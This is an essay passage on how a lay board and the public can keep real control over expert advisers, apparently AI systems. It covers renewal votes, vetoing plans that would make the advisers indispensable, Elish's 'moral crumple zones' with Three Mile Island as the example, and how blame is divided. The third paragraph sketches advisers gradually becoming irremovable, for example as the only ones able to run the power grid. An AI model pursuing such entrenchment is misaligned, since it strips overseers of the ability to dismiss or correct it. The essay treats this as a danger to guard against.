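People might accept advisers they can't fully check if they can stop taking the advice. Viehoff sees being unable to stop as one of the main dangers in obeying experts without understanding why, because often nobody has both the power and the incentive to step in when things go wrong. He notes that voters can remove politicians they consider morally incompetent, but he doubts that this would keep politicians reliable enough to have authority as experts. If it did, he says, the result would be a democratic form of expert rule that might be quite unobjectionable.

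Rejecting one plan doesn't end the arrangement, because the same advisers will write the next one. A better way to keep that option open would be a law ending the advisers' role every four years unless the public renewed it. The advisers would then lose their position if people were undecided or distracted. Viehoff gives another reason for short terms, which is that the qualities that make officials reliable may change as new problems arise. Someone writing rules to last a century should therefore be more cautious about favoring today's experts than someone choosing an official for four years.

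Renewal votes alone can't protect the public's ability to dismiss its advisers. After twenty years, the advisers may be the only people who can run the power grid, and the public could end their role only by accepting blackouts. The plans that created this dependence might each have looked harmless. A board that votes on individual plans can veto the one that would make the advisers indispensable, which an occasional vote on the advisers can't do. Of the reasons that don't depend on the board's technical judgment, this seems the best one for voting on plans. It covers only plans that would be hard to reverse, and it still assumes that the board can recognize them.

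### A vote that could never go the other way

All of these reasons assume that the board can refuse. If its members always adopt the advisers' opinion, or if the advisers can resubmit a rejected plan until a panel approves it, the board's approval is like a consent form that a patient signs during the operation. The signature wouldn't be consent, though the hospital could still use it in court as evidence of consent.

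*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how such blame works in automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person with limited control over a system who absorbs the blame when it fails, protecting the system's reputation and the people who designed or managed it.

Her first example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. The accident had begun with clogged filters, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with them. A presidential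 commission found systemic problems, but early headlines blamed human error, and the commission also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

Elish doesn't deny that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that attention settled on them and away from the designers, managers and regulators who had determined what they could see. Board members could end up in the same position. If they could follow only forty of a plan's three hundred pages and it failed because of an assumption in the rest, the public would still remember that they had approved it. The vote would have protected the advisers without giving the board any real control.

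The board doesn't have to reject the advisers' plans often to escape this objection, but there must be some plan it would refuse. Before seeing a proposal, members could write down what would lead them to reject it, such as permanent control by the advisers' program. A test plan that deliberately includes one of these features could then show whether they do reject it. Members also need to vote secretly and keep their seats whatever they decide, and a rejected plan must not go unchanged to a friendlier panel.

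Lay ratifiers also need a tolerable option to fall back on if they refuse. A dying patient can still consent to the only operation that might save him, because the surgeon didn't cause his illness, but not if she hid other treatments until it was too late to try them. Advisers who present a single plan the day before a deadline put a board under the same kind of pressure. The board should therefore be able to demand an alternative early, including a plan for what to do if it says no.

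The record of the vote should state what the advisers and the board are each responsible for. Suppose the advisers certify that a plan has at most a 1 percent chance of killing a thousand people, and the board certifies that the benefits justify that risk. If the true chance was 20 percent and the advisers should have known it, they are responsible for the error. If the estimate was sound but people later decide that nobody should have taken such a risk, the board has to explain its choice. The board should also answer for a contradiction between two pages that any careful reader could have noticed, but not for a mistaken assumption that such a reader would have missed.
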